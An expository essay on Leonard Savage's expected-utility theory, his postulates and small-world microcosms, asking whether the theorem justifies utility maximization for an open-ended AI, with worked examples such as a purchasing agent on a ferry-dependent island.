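# Savage's small-world restriction and utility functions for open-ended AI

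## Savage's theory and the two kinds of world

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choice will lead to. Its standard rule is to maximize expected utility. The agent gives every possible outcome a number, called its utility, that measures how good the outcome is. For each option, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by the outcome's probability and adds up the products. It then picks the option with the largest total. Economists and statisticians apply the rule to insurance, investment and the design of experiments. Writers on artificial intelligence often use it to describe an ideally rational machine, which has a utility function, beliefs about the world, and a procedure that searches for the best act.

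Suppose a company builds such a machine, gives it a utility function that rises with the company's value ten years from now, and asks it to do whatever lawfully helps. An engineer could list on one sheet of paper the unknowns that matter when deciding how many loaves a bakery should bake for Saturday, but nobody could do the same for this task. The result may depend on interest rates, a competitor's unpublished research, how regulators react to the machine itself, or inventions nobody has thought of yet. To compute an expected utility, the machine needs probabilities for all the ways these things might combine and a utility for each outcome. What reason is there to think that a rational agent in this position has such numbers, or ought to act on them?

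The usual answer goes back to a theorem that the American statistician Leonard Savage proved in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). He showed that an agent whose preferences meet seven consistency conditions chooses as though it had a probability for every event and a utility for every consequence, and maximized expected utility. He also believed that people could apply the theory only to small, isolated problems cut out of the larger problem of how to live. The theorem may therefore not support maximizing expected utility for an AI with an unrestricted task. To judge whether it does, and whether anyone can say exactly where its support ends, one has to know what the theorem assumes.

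### States, consequences and acts

Savage introduced his vocabulary with the example of making an omelet. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and a helper takes over. The helper must either use a sixth, unbroken egg or waste it, without knowing whether it is rotten.

| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Omelet of six eggs | No omelet, and five good eggs lost |
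| Break it into a saucer first | Omelet of six eggs, and a saucer to wash | Omelet of five eggs, and a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Omelet of five eggs, and one good egg lost | Omelet of five eggs |

The two columns are states, which are descriptions of the world that resolve every uncertainty relevant to the decision. Any set of states is an event. The six cells are consequences. A consequence is anything that may happen to the decision-maker as the result of an act in a state, and it can involve money, health, the approval of friends or the well-being of strangers. The three rows are acts. Formally, an act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state, so two acts with the same consequence in every state are the same act.

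If the helper does not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet of six, the table has too few columns. Savage's remedy is to use four states, one for each combination of whether the egg is rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelet. In general, whatever the agent is unsure of goes into the states. That list is short for the egg, but it is hard to see where it would end for the company's AI.

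The theory also requires many more preferences than a choice among three rows would need. Two states and six consequences allow 36 different functions, and the helper must be able to rank all of them. Six of these are constant acts, which yield the same consequence in every state. One constant act delivers a six-egg omelet whether the sixth egg is good or rotten, which is impossible if the egg is rotten. Molnar (2017), in *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility*, defends the requirement by arguing that one can add imaginary options without changing the agent's preferences among the real ones. That is true, but it does little to justify the requirement, because the proof derives its probabilities and utilities from comparisons that include the imaginary acts. It cannot derive them for an agent with no definite preferences about those acts.

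### The seven postulates

Savage called his conditions postulates and numbered them P1 to P7. In plain words they run as follows.

- P1: The agent can compare any two acts, and its comparisons are transitive (if it does not prefer f to g, or g to h, then it does not prefer f to h). This gives a single ranking, which numbers can then mirror.
- P2: When two acts agree outside some event, the preference between them depends only on what they yield inside it. This gives a meaning to "prefers f to g, given that B happens".
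- P3: Learning that an event has happened never changes the ranking of consequences, unless the agent had treated that event as virtually impossible. This fixes one ranking of consequences for all states.
- P4: Which of two events the agent would rather stake a prize on does not depend on the prize. This lets its bets reveal which event it thinks more probable.
- P5: The agent prefers at least one consequence to at least one other. This excludes total indifference, under which bets would reveal nothing.
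- P6: If the agent prefers one act to another, then for any consequence one can divide the states into finitely many events so improbable that putting that consequence into either act, on any one of those events, leaves the preference as it was. This turns a ranking of events into numerical probabilities.
- P7: If every consequence of an act g is at least as good as an act f taken as a whole, then g is at least as good as f, and likewise with "bad" for "good". The same holds given any event. This extends the result to acts with infinitely many possible consequences.

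P2 is the formal version of what Savage called the sure-thing principle. In his example, a businessman is deciding whether to buy a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win, so he buys without waiting for the result. Savage knew of no other principle beyond logic that people accept so readily, except perhaps the demand for a consistent ranking.

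P3 restricts what can count as a consequence. Suppose someone going on a picnic can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket, and prefers the suit. On hearing that there will be no water nearby, they prefer the racket. If owning the suit and owning the racket are consequences, P3 fails. Savage replied that the consequences are instead things like a swim with friends, or sitting on a hot beach with a new racket while the friends swim, and news about the location does not reverse the ranking of those. Mandolesi (2017), in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, treats an example with umbrellas and sunglasses in the same way. The reply works, but a consequence now has to include everything that makes it good or bad for the agent, so descriptions of consequences get longer, just as descriptions of states did.

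P6 requires infinitely many states. If there were only finitely many, some state would have the smallest probability above zero and could not be divided into less probable events. The omelet table has only two states, so it does not satisfy the postulates. Adding a coin fixes this, because each state then records the condition of the egg and an endless series of heads and tails, and the first n tosses divide the states into 2ⁿ events. Savage thought this made P6 easy to accept. Someone who would rather stake a prize on event C than on event B can surely choose a coin, fair or not, and toss it enough times that adding one particular sequence to B would not change the preference.

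A consequence of infinite value would violate P6, because it would outweigh every other consideration no matter how improbable the event that led to it. Molnar imagines an economist who accepts the other six postulates but not P6, because it implies that one would risk one's life for a penny if the odds were good enough. Molnar proposes a weaker form of P6 for such people. Savage rejected the idea that death is infinitely bad, arguing that nobody who believed it would cross a street to greet a friend.

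### What the theorem derives

Assume that an agent's preferences satisfy P1 to P7. Then there is a probability P, defined on every event, and a utility U, defined on every consequence, such that the agent prefers f to g exactly when

∫ U(f(s)) dP(s) > ∫ U(g(s)) dP(s).

Here s runs over the states, and f(s) is the consequence of act f in state s. With finitely many consequences, each side is a sum of utilities, each multiplied by its probability. The assumptions concern only a ranking of acts, and the proof derives both probability and utility from that ranking.

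The omelet example shows how the finished rule works. The six-egg omelet has a utility of 1 and the ruined one has a utility of 0. The other utilities are invented: 0.95 for six eggs with a saucer to wash, 0.75 for five eggs with a saucer to wash, 0.80 for a plain five-egg omelet, and 0.78 for a five-egg omelet with a good egg lost. If p is the probability that the egg is rotten, breaking it into the bowl has an expected utility of 1 − p, using the saucer has 0.95 − 0.20p, and throwing the egg away has 0.78 + 0.02p. The bowl is best when p is below 1/16, throwing the egg away is best when p is above roughly 0.77, and the saucer is best between those values.

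Savage derives probabilities from choices between bets. Suppose an agent can choose between a prize if A happens and the same prize if B happens. If it prefers to bet on A, then A is more probable for that agent. These preferences rank events by probability without assigning numbers. P6 makes it possible to divide the states into n events of nearly equal probability, for arbitrarily large n. For any event B, let k be the largest number of these events that together are no more probable than B. P(B) is the limit of k/n as n grows.

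Once probabilities are available, Savage shows that the agent's attitude to an act with finitely many consequences depends only on the probability of each consequence, not on which events produce it. He can then define utilities by assigning 0 to a bad consequence and 1 to a good one. The utility of any consequence ranked between them is the unique probability q at which the agent is indifferent between having that consequence for certain and taking a gamble that yields the good one with probability q and the bad one otherwise.

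Only one P fits a given set of preferences. It is finitely additive, which means that the probability that one of two incompatible events occurs is the sum of their probabilities, but the postulates do not guarantee the corresponding rule for an infinite sequence of events. The utility function is less tightly fixed, because replacing U with aU + b, where a is positive, leaves every preference the same, much as a temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. So no consequence is twice as good as another in any absolute sense, although one difference in utility can be twice as large as another.

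The utility function also has to be bounded above and below. Savage did not realize this in 1954. In a footnote to the second edition, he reports that he and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn had since discovered it, to his surprise. If the company made the AI's utility proportional to money, for sums of any size, the AI could not satisfy all seven postulates.

Many readers meet expected utility through an older theorem, published in 1944 by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Their agent ranks lotteries, which are lists of rewards with a probability attached to each. The probabilities are given as part of the problem, as they are in roulette. Mandolesi sets out the four axioms. The agent can compare any two lotteries, and its comparisons are transitive. If it prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B and some other mixture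 is worse. And if it prefers A to B, it still does after each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third lottery. These axioms imply a utility function, again free in its zero and its unit, whose expected value ranks the lotteries. They don't imply anything about what the agent should believe. Fishburn (1988) therefore classes von Neumann and Morgenstern's work as a theory of preference under risk, and places Savage, along with the philosopher Frank Ramsey, under uncertainty. Savage took the utility half of his proof almost whole from the earlier work and added the half that yields probabilities. An open-ended AI can't do without that second half, because nobody can give the company's AI the true odds that a regulator will shut it down.

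### One policy or many decisions

Real choices come in sequence, and the omelet table seems to ignore this. If the egg ruins the omelet, the helper has to find some other breakfast and placate the cook. Savage answered that the table listed too few acts. It should replace "break it into the bowl" with several acts, such as "break it into the bowl and, if that goes wrong, make toast" and "break it into the bowl and, if that goes wrong, take the family to a restaurant." Each of these is a policy, a plan that covers every contingency. A sequence of decisions then becomes a single choice among policies, and the formal theory leaves out time. Savage had the practice of statistics in mind. Most experimenters of his day collected their data and then asked a statistician what to conclude, whereas statisticians wanted to settle the design and the analysis together before any data were collected.

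P2 allows this folding of many choices into one. Suppose an agent will learn whether B holds and must then take f or g. Beforehand it has four policies: f in either case, g in either case, f if B holds and g if not, or the reverse. Savage showed that taking f if B holds is part of some best policy if and only if the agent does not prefer g to f given B. The agent therefore acts the same way whether it plans ahead or waits to learn whether B holds. The argument assumes that the agent had already considered B as a possibility.

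Savage summed up the planning approach in the proverb "Look before you leap" and contrasted it with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Following the first proverb to its extreme would mean choosing, once, a single policy for the rest of one's life, considering every state the universe might be in. This choice is the grand decision, and the problem it answers is the grand world, whose states and consequences include everything relevant. Savage dismissed the idea that any human being could make such a decision.

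Savage still kept "look before you leap" by giving "cross that bridge when you come to it" a limited role. He took the second proverb to mean artificially confining one's attention to a problem so small that one *can* look before leaping within it. Such a problem is a small world, a simplified decision problem whose states group many detailed states together and whose consequences are themselves still uncertain. For example, the consequence "omelet of six eggs" looks final, but it leaves open what happens at the meal, where the family might argue and let the food go cold.

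A dozen eggs, any of which may be rotten, illustrate the grouping. They have 4,096 possible states, but someone who cares only about the one brown egg can work with two, each of which stands for 2,048 of the original states. The smaller world still covers every state but ignores some distinctions between them. Savage thought that using the larger of two worlds does no harm in principle, and he admitted he was tempted to always use the largest, the entire past, present and future of the universe. He held back because this description is vague, and he suspected that nobody could make it precise without spoiling its universality. He had no rule for choosing a small world, which people do by judgment and experience, and he doubted that a complete rule existed.

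Savage's theory thus describes an agent that faces the grand world, although he recommended it for use in small ones. This difference doesn't matter for the bakery's software, because a person has already set the limits of the problem before the software starts. The company's AI has no such limits, so either the AI or somebody at the company must set them without a rule, or the AI must attempt the grand decision.

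### Justification, specification and behaviour

People tend to conflate three questions about an open-ended AI: whether Savage's theorem justifies maximizing expected utility for this agent, whether anyone can write down a utility function for it, and whether it will in fact behave as a maximizer. The answers can differ, and the restriction to small worlds affects each question differently.

Savage saw his postulates chiefly as a standard for checking one's own decisions, as logic is for checking one's beliefs. When he caught himself preferring f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt the discomfort of a contradiction and found it easy to give up one of the three preferences. Mandolesi mentions a harsher argument, that others can exploit an agent with circular preferences by repeatedly taking money from it. Neither argument compels everyone, and Savage conceded that he could not really refute a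 person who knowingly broke the postulates and was content to follow taste. The theorem's support therefore depends on the appeal of all seven postulates. If an agent has no sensible way to rank acts whose consequences it cannot picture, P1 is no longer compelling and the rest of the argument fails. Satisfying the postulates also does not make an agent right, since two agents with the same evidence can both satisfy them and hold different probabilities.

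A proof that a utility function exists does not specify the function. Savage derives the function from preferences, whereas a designer writes the function first and the machine's preferences follow from it. Given a rich enough set of states, a machine that perfectly maximized the expected value of any bounded, non-constant function would satisfy Savage's postulates. A designer therefore cannot use the postulates to tell a function that captures what the company's owners want from one that would ruin them.

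How the AI will behave is an empirical question. Savage allowed that one could read his postulates as predictions about people, but called the resulting theory crude and shallow, though practical in suitably limited domains. Mandolesi notes that even intelligent, well-educated people depart from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, especially when rewards are large and probabilities small. A machine is also limited by its finite computing power. Savage's ideal agent makes no logical errors, so it can never be unsure of a digit of π, and deliberation takes it no time or effort. He suspected that trying to account for the time and effort of deliberation within the decision would lead to an infinite regress. No physical computer meets these conditions except on very simple problems. An AI with an explicit utility function may therefore make choices that no utility function fits. A trained system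 may also act much like a maximizer over a range of familiar tasks even though nobody wrote a utility function for it.

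## When a small world gives the same answers as the grand world

The omelet table leaves out nearly everything in the helper's life, yet Savage wanted people to act on tables like it. That is reasonable only if the small problem works the same way as the whole one. In the fifth chapter of his book, he tried to state when it does. For want of a better method, he wrote as though the grand world already had a probability P for every event and a utility for every consequence, then compared small worlds with it. This comparison can show whether a small world faithfully represents the grand one, but not that an agent has P in the first place, which is what is in doubt for an open-ended AI.

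### Jones and the car

In Savage's example, Jones can buy a sedan for a thousand dollars, buy a convertible at the same price, or buy neither and keep the money. On the simplest analysis, he is choosing among three sure things. Savage thought this analysis might be adequate for some purposes, but he pointed out that the value of each choice depends on things Jones doesn't know. The convertible is more fragile than the sedan, and makes up for that only if he can arrange a long vacation somewhere warm and scenic. If someone in his family falls ill, he will wish he had kept the cash. If prices are about to rise steeply, he will be better off with almost any durable goods than with money.

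"Owning the convertible" is therefore an act in the grand world, since its final consequences depend on which state occurs, including what happens with vacations, illnesses and prices. Savage concluded that a consequence in the strict sense is an idealization that perhaps nobody can approximate well. Anyone analyzing an isolated problem has to treat acts with uncertain results as sure consequences.

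Savage then offers Jones a choice of lottery tickets. Each will win him the sedan, the convertible, a thousand dollars or nothing. A state of this small world specifies which prize goes with each ticket. The consequences are the four prizes. All four, including "nothing", are uncertain in the grand world, because Jones's life without a car is as unpredictable as his life with one.

The general construction takes three steps. First, we partition the states of the grand world into groups, as with the dozen eggs, and treat each group as a small-world state. A small-world event is a set of these groups, so it is also a grand-world event, made up of all the states in those groups. Second, we choose a finite number of grand-world acts to serve as small-world consequences, or prizes. Third, we define a small-world act as any function that assigns a prize to every small-world state.

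A small-world act assigns a prize to each group of grand-world states, and each prize yields an outcome that can depend on which state in the group obtains. The act therefore determines a final outcome in every grand-world state, so it corresponds to exactly one grand-world act. By definition, the agent ranks small-world acts in the same order as their corresponding grand-world acts.

This last stipulation means that an agent choosing among small-world acts can't make a choice it would reject in the grand world. But the probabilities that an observer, or the agent itself, infers from those choices may be wrong.

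### Which postulates carry over

Because the grand world already has utilities, Savage replaces each final consequence with its utility. A grand-world act f is then a function from states to numbers, and the agent ranks acts by their expected value E(f). The expected value of f given that event B occurs is written E(f | B).

Three of the seven postulates hold in every small world. P1 holds because a complete and transitive ranking of all grand-world acts is also complete and transitive over the ones that correspond to small-world acts. P2 holds because two small-world acts that agree outside an event correspond to grand-world acts that also agree outside it. P7 extends the theory to acts with infinitely many consequences, and a small world has only finitely many prizes.

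The other four need checking. P5 is the easiest, since it requires only that the agent prefer at least one prize to another. P6 fails in any small world with a finite number of states, no matter how finely the grand world can be divided, but adding a coin or a spinner fixes this, as it did in the omelet example.

For P3 to hold, learning about the small world must never change how the agent ranks the prizes. Suppose Jones would rather have a thousand dollars than the sedan, but would prefer the sedan if he knew that prices were about to double. P3 fails if the small-world states record what happens to prices, but it holds if they record only which numbers are drawn from a drum, because Jones learns nothing about inflation from the draw. The prizes are the same in both cases, so whether they satisfy P3 depends on which events the agent will bet on.

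P4 is a condition on pairs of prizes, since every bet involves a better prize for winning and a worse one for losing. A small world with only two prizes has only one such pair, so P4 can't fail there.

A small world that passes these four checks satisfies all seven postulates, and Savage called it a pseudo-microcosm. He found it encouraging that almost any small world can be enlarged into one without overwhelming difficulty. An earlier example in his book shows the care this takes. A man has taken a brown egg and a white egg from his icebox, and some observers want to know which he thinks more likely to be good. They offer him a dollar if the egg he names proves good, and they promise to replace both eggs with good ones in any event. Without the replacement, a man who won the dollar might also have lost half his breakfast to a bad egg, and the dollar might matter more to him in that case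 than if both eggs were good, or less. With the replacement, he gets two good eggs regardless, and only the dollar depends on the condition of the original eggs.

### The probability that the bets reveal

In a pseudo-microcosm, one can work out from P the single probability that fits the agent's bets.

Let h be a better prize and g a worse one. A bet on B delivers h if B happens and g if it doesn't. Compared with simply having g, the bet adds the difference h − g in the states of B and adds nothing elsewhere. Its expected value is therefore

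E(bet on B) = E(g) + P(B)·E(h−g | B).

The term E(g) is the same for every event, so the agent prefers to bet on whichever event has the larger P(B)·E(h−g | B). These products are not yet probabilities, because for an event that is certain to happen the product is E(h−g) rather than 1. Dividing by E(h−g) puts that right:

Q(B) = P(B)·E(h−g | B) / E(h−g).

Q is a probability. It is 1 for a certain event, and its value for a union of incompatible events is the sum of their values. It is never negative, because P3 guarantees that h is better than g given any event that matters. It also ranks events as the agent's bets do, and P6 ensures that no other probability does so. Savage's method of deriving probabilities from bets therefore yields Q in this small world.

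By the formula, the ratio of Q(B) to P(B) is the average advantage of h over g when B happens, divided by its average advantage overall. So if the prize is worth more than average when B happens, the agent bets on B as if B were more probable than it believes, and if the prize is worth less, as if B were less probable.

The utilities behave better. By P4, every pair of prizes must give the same Q, so for any prizes f and f′,

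P(B)·E(f−f′ | B) = Q(B)·E(f−f′).

Now take any small-world act, and suppose that it delivers prize r₁ on event B₁, prize r₂ on event B₂, and so on, where exactly one of these events must happen. Its expected value in the grand world is E(g) plus the sum of the terms P(Bᵢ)·E(rᵢ−g | Bᵢ). The equation above turns each of these terms into Q(Bᵢ)·E(rᵢ−g). Since the Q(Bᵢ) add up to 1, the parts that contain g cancel, and what remains is

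Q(B₁)·E(r₁) + Q(B₂)·E(r₂) + …

So the agent maximizes expected utility within the small world, with Q as its probability and E(r), the expected value of prize r in the grand world, as the utility of r. The argument works for any pseudo-microcosm, however far Q is from P, which Savage found somewhat surprising.

He reserved the word microcosm for a pseudo-microcosm in which the probabilities agree as well. By the formula, Q(B) equals P(B) for every event exactly when

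E(f−f′ | B) = E(f−f′)

for every pair of prizes f and f′ and every small-world event B that has a positive probability. In words, the average advantage of one prize over another must not depend on which small-world event happens. The prizes themselves may be worth more in some events than in others, provided they rise and fall together. If a storm makes everything ten units worse, whatever the agent wins, the condition still holds.

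In a pseudo-microcosm it is enough to check this equation for one pair of prizes of unequal value, because P4 ties all the pairs together. Savage also noted that the equation, if it holds for every pair, almost makes the postulates redundant. By his account it implies all of them but P6. (Strictly, one has to assume P5 as well, since a set of equally good prizes meets the condition and leaves the agent with nothing to prefer.)

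### A counterexample on the unit square

Savage gave a mathematical example to show that a small world's probabilities can differ from the grand world's. The states of the grand world are the points (x, y) of a unit square, and the probability of any region is its area. Each state of the small world specifies only x, so it is a vertical line through the square. The prizes are zero and a finite number of multiples of one positive function h(x, y).

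This small world satisfies all the postulates. P3 holds because twice h is better than h, and h is better than zero, on any vertical strip. The difference between any two prizes is a multiple of h, so every pair of prizes leads to the same Q, and P4 holds. P6 holds because one can cut the square into strips as narrow as one likes. But Q gives each strip a weight proportional to the total of h over that strip, rather than to its area, so it agrees with P only if h has the same average on every vertical line.

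For example, if h(x, y) = 1 + 4xy, its average along the vertical line at x is 1 + 2x and its average over the whole square is 2, so the density of Q at x is ½ + x. The left half of the square has probability 1/2, but the agent bets on it as though its probability were 3/8. No bet within the small world can reveal the discrepancy, because the value of every prize increases towards the right in the same proportion.

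### A purchasing agent and a ferry

The same thing can happen to a machine with an ordinary job. Suppose an AI system buys stock for a shop on an island that depends on a ferry. Let B be the event that the ferry runs tomorrow, and suppose that the agent gives it a probability of 0.5. The better prize h is a stock of heaters, already on the island, and the worse prize g is no heaters. Storms stop the ferry, and they also make people cold, so the heaters are worth more when the ferry doesn't run. The advantage of having them averages 2 units if it runs and 6 units if it doesn't:

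E(h−g | B) = 2 and E(h−g | not B) = 6.

Overall, E(h−g) = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 4. Adding a spinner that can stop anywhere on a circle and has no connection with the weather, the ferry or the demand for heaters satisfies P6. Each small-world state records whether the ferry runs and where the spinner stops. With only two prizes, P4 can't fail. P3 and P5 hold because heaters are better than no heaters whatever happens. The small world is a pseudo-microcosm.

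If the agent stakes the heaters on the ferry, the bet adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 unit to the value of having none. If it stakes them on the spinner stopping in an arc of probability c, the bet adds 4c units. It is indifferent between the two bets when c is 0.25. An observer who uses the spinner as a measuring rod will conclude that the agent gives the ferry a probability of 0.25, and the formula agrees:

Q(B) = 0.5 × 2 / 4 = 0.25.

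The agent's bets against the ferry fit this figure exactly. Staking the heaters on the ferry *not* running adds 3 units, as much as an arc of probability 0.75 would. More bets of the same kind will give the same wrong number. Adding a double stock of heaters as a prize won't help either if it is worth twice as much as a single stock in all weathers, because that reproduces the unit square.

A different kind of prize exposes the problem. Let k be worth exactly one unit more than g in every state. Because this advantage is the same whether or not the ferry runs, bets with k as the prize reveal a probability of 0.5. Now let the agent choose between staking a prize on the ferry and staking it on a spinner event with a probability of 0.4. The entries below show how much each bet adds to the value of having g.

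| Bet | Heaters as the prize | k as the prize |
|---|---|---|
| On the ferry running | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| On the spinner event | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |

The agent would rather bet on the spinner when the prize is heaters and on the ferry when the prize is k. Its choice of event depends on the prize, so P4 fails. Bets that pay heaters for winning and k for losing imply yet another probability that the ferry runs. Heaters are better than k by 1 unit if the ferry runs and by 5 if it doesn't, which averages 3 when each case has probability 0.5. The implied probability is therefore 0.5 × 1 / 3, or one sixth.

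The agent has done nothing irrational. It maximizes expected value in the grand world, and it has always believed that the ferry is as likely to run as not. P4 fails because the small world treats "heaters" as a single prize even though their value depends on the state, which decision theorists call state-dependent utility. One could split the prize into "heaters in a storm" and "heaters in calm weather", but the theory would then require the agent to rank more imaginary acts, including one that delivers heaters in a storm on a calm day.

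The gap is larger when the prize's value depends more on the event. If the heaters were worth 3.9 units when the ferry runs and 4.1 when it doesn't, Q(B) would be 0.4875, and few people would mind the error.

### Taking 0.25 for a forecast

Suppose an engineer observes the agent's bets on heaters, infers a probability of 0.25, and records it as the agent's forecast that the ferry will run. Over the following months, the ferry runs on about half of such days. The engineer concludes that the agent is too pessimistic and retrains it until its bets imply 0.5. But the agent's actual forecast was already correct, and the retraining has either made it wrong or changed how much the agent values heaters in a storm.

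The number also causes harm when someone uses it for a different decision. Suppose another system must decide whether to send a truck to meet the ferry. Sending the truck costs 4 units and brings in 10 if the ferry runs. At a probability of 0.5, the expected gain is 1 unit, so the system should send the truck. At 0.25, the expected loss is 1.5 units, so it should not. The 0.25 included information about heaters, which is irrelevant to this decision.

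A more careful engineer might know that heaters are worth more in a storm but still make the mistake of weighting the two values by the inferred probability Q. That gives 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 6 = 5 units for the stock, when the right answer is 4. The calculation counts the storm's effect on value twice, because the agent's bets already reflected it. Q gives correct choices only when paired with the single average utility of 4.

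The opposite mistake is at least as easy to make. An engineer with a good weather service accurately sets the probability of the ferry at 0.5 and gives heaters a single score of 4, their true average value. In this model, staking the heaters on the ferry adds 0.5 × 4 = 2 units, which is better than staking them on a spinner event of probability 0.4, which adds 1.6. In the grand world the ferry bet adds only 1 unit, so the spinner bet is better. When a small world isn't a microcosm, combining an accurate probability with an accurate average utility can lead to the wrong act.

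The agent's responses to evidence may not reveal the mistake. Suppose it receives a report that is three times as likely if the ferry will run as if it won't, and that has no other bearing on what heaters are worth. The agent's probability that the ferry will run rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the probability implied by its bets rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Both changes follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, so an engineer who sees only the second would find nothing wrong.

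It might be simpler to ask the agent what it thinks. Savage had little interest in doing this with people, because he considered a state of mind extraneous to a theory of decision if it showed only in answers to questions. He preferred to observe choices or, as a compromise, to ask people what they would choose. In the ferry example, however, the agent's choices are misleading, while an honest answer to the direct question would be 0.5.

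Researchers can now ask language models both kinds of question. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares the probabilities that models report in medical diagnosis problems with the actions they take. It gives falsifiable conditions under which the reported probabilities can't be the true beliefs of any rational agent. A conflict between reports and actions is informative, but its meaning depends on what one assumes about utilities. The purchasing agent would report 0.5 and bet as though it believed 0.25. A tester who assumed that heaters are worth the same whatever the weather would wrongly call it incoherent.

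### How far Savage trusted small worlds

To check whether a small world is a microcosm, one has to compare the average advantage of a prize across events, and each average has to account for everything else that might happen. An agent that could compute these averages reliably would have little need for a small world. Savage found two ways around this difficulty, but neither satisfied him.

One way is to use prizes like k, which are worth the same in every state of the grand world. If two such prizes differ in value, the microcosm condition automatically holds for that pair, and in a pseudo-microcosm one such pair is enough. But it is hard to name a prize of this kind. Even money may not qualify, because, as Savage observed, a cash prize is an opportunity to choose among purchases, and on the island the best purchase might well be a heater. To be sure that a prize is worth the same in every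 state, one has to have considered every state. Savage admitted that a conversation with Francesco Brambilla had forced him to accept this point.

The other way is to bet on events that have nothing to do with the prizes. When someone draws numbered tickets from a drum, the result affects an ordinary person's life only through the rules of the lottery. A car is worth the same to Jones whichever number comes up, at least if nobody he deals with holds a ticket. More exactly, the events are statistically independent of the acts that serve as prizes, which implies the microcosm condition. Savage was confident about such cases but admitted that he could not formally analyze the source of his confidence. He thought a simple description of independence in terms of preferences would help.

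This covers the spinner but not the ferry, and the purchasing agent needed a probability for the ferry. The same problem is likely to be worse for an AI whose task is to raise the value of a whole company. It needs probabilities for changes in interest rates, new regulations and competitors' inventions, any of which could change the value of almost every asset it might hold. Most of the events for which the lottery argument works best don't matter to the company.

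Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, gave games of chance a more central place. He argued that people construct small worlds as frameworks for judging probability and utility. He saw an expected-utility analysis as only an argument by analogy, comparing the problem at hand to a gambler's problem in a pure game of chance. The analogy is strong in some cases and weak in others, and sometimes a different kind of argument is better. On this view, the microcosm condition describes one way the analogy has to hold, which is that a given prize must be worth the same to the gambler wherever the wheel stops. An engineer still has to judge whether the ferry is enough like a roulette wheel, and Shafer treats that judgment as part of the argument but gives no test for it.

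Savage thought the chance of being misled by a pseudo-microcosm that isn't a microcosm was remote, though he offered this as a feeling and gave no argument for it beyond cases like the lottery. But he was bothered that he could find no criterion people could apply in practice. The condition he had derived seemed impossible to verify without taking the grand world "much too seriously", and he considered this at least a ground for caution.

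## What the representation theorem requires when a state describes everything

Savage was wary of taking the grand world too seriously, but an engineer who gives the company's AI an unrestricted task may see no alternative. Suppose that each state settles every fact that could affect the company, each consequence is a complete history of the world, and the utility function assigns a number to each history. Nothing lies outside this model, so the engineer need not worry that a larger model would give different probabilities. But besides the seven postulates, the theorem's proof relies on assumptions about which acts the agent can rank and what an act can change. These assumptions are slightly implausible for the omelet table and much less plausible for complete histories.

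### Constant acts

Savage's method of finding utilities needs a constant act for every consequence, meaning an act that produces that consequence in every state, though he never listed this among his postulates. Some of these acts are impossible, such as one that produces a good six-egg omelet even when one of the six eggs is rotten. The company's AI has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose the company owns warehouses in a river city, and in some states the city is flooded. The city can't be dry in those states, so an AI that ranks the act "the city is dry, whatever the state" is ranking an impossible act.

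A more powerful machine would not cope any better, because Savage's ideal agent makes no logical errors and so would notice the contradiction at once. In *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, Gaifman and Liu (2018) distinguish unlimited powers of deduction, which they are willing to grant the ideal agent, from unlimited powers of conceiving the impossible. The kitchen helper may be able to picture the miraculous omelet, but the theory also requires him to take it seriously enough to rank it alongside everyday possibilities.

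A defender can reply that only the value of a consequence matters, so an equally good outcome can replace the impossible one. This works if the AI cares only about the company's wealth and the insurance pays enough after a flood to leave the company just as rich. But if the AI's utility function ranks the best history without a flood above every history with one, that best history has no substitute in a state where the flood happens.

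Gaifman and Liu show that Savage's theory can manage with far fewer constant acts. Deriving probabilities takes only two of them, one better than the other, because the agent reveals its probabilities by staking the better consequence on events. They then derive utilities without adding any more. Let the two constant acts be receiving no payment, with utility 0, and receiving a large payment, with utility 1. Let A be the event that the river stays within its banks, with probability 0.8, and let a be a prosperous year in a dry city, which is possible only if A happens. The AI compares two acts:

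- a if A happens, and no payment otherwise;
- the large payment if B happens, and no payment otherwise, where B is some part of A.

Suppose the AI is indifferent when B has probability 0.6. Then a must have utility 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 × 1. The AI never has to consider a dry city in a flood.

This method covers only acts with finitely many consequences, and each consequence must be one that some act yields on an event the agent doesn't treat as virtually impossible. Gaifman and Liu leave open whether a modified P7 could extend the method. They think it is worth having despite these limits because real decisions involve a finite number of options and outcomes, which seems right for the warehouses.

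The two remaining constant acts are the harder part for an open-ended AI. The same payment is possible whether or not the city floods, but a complete history includes the weather, so it can't occur both in a state where the city floods and in one where it doesn't. Gaifman and Liu report Fishburn's observation that two states may have no possible consequences in common. If consequences are complete histories, no two states that differ in any recorded fact share a consequence. The AI then has no constant acts, and the derivation can't start. To start it, the engineer has to leave something out of the consequences, perhaps by recording the company's profit but not the flood.

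Gaifman and Liu also drop Savage's assumption that the agent can combine infinitely many events into one, which requires at least as many events as there are real numbers. Their proof uses only finite combinations, and a countable list of events is enough. This brings the theory somewhat closer to what a computer can represent, since a computer could give each event on such a list a finite name. The list must still be infinite, because P6 requires ever finer divisions of the states.

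### Utility that depends on the state

Leaving the flood out of the consequences brings back the problem of the heaters. A million dollars of profit may be worth more in a ruined city than in a prosperous one, or less. The economist Robert Aumann raised this kind of objection in a letter to Savage, published as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). In his example, Mr. Smith's wife must have an operation that will either cure or kill her. Someone offers Smith bets on the outcome to learn how probable he thinks her survival is, but money may have a very different value to him if she dies.

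Savage replied later that month. He agreed that the difficulties were serious but was prepared to live with them until someone found something better. He saw his theory as a framework into which he hoped to fit a large class of decisions, even if that meant some forcing and some offense to common sense. For instance, he was willing to say that he would not mind being hanged if it did no harm to his health or reputation, and to contemplate Mrs. Smith dying and returning to her husband in good health. Talking this way keeps the value of a consequence the same in every state, but it relies on the impossible acts described in the previous section.

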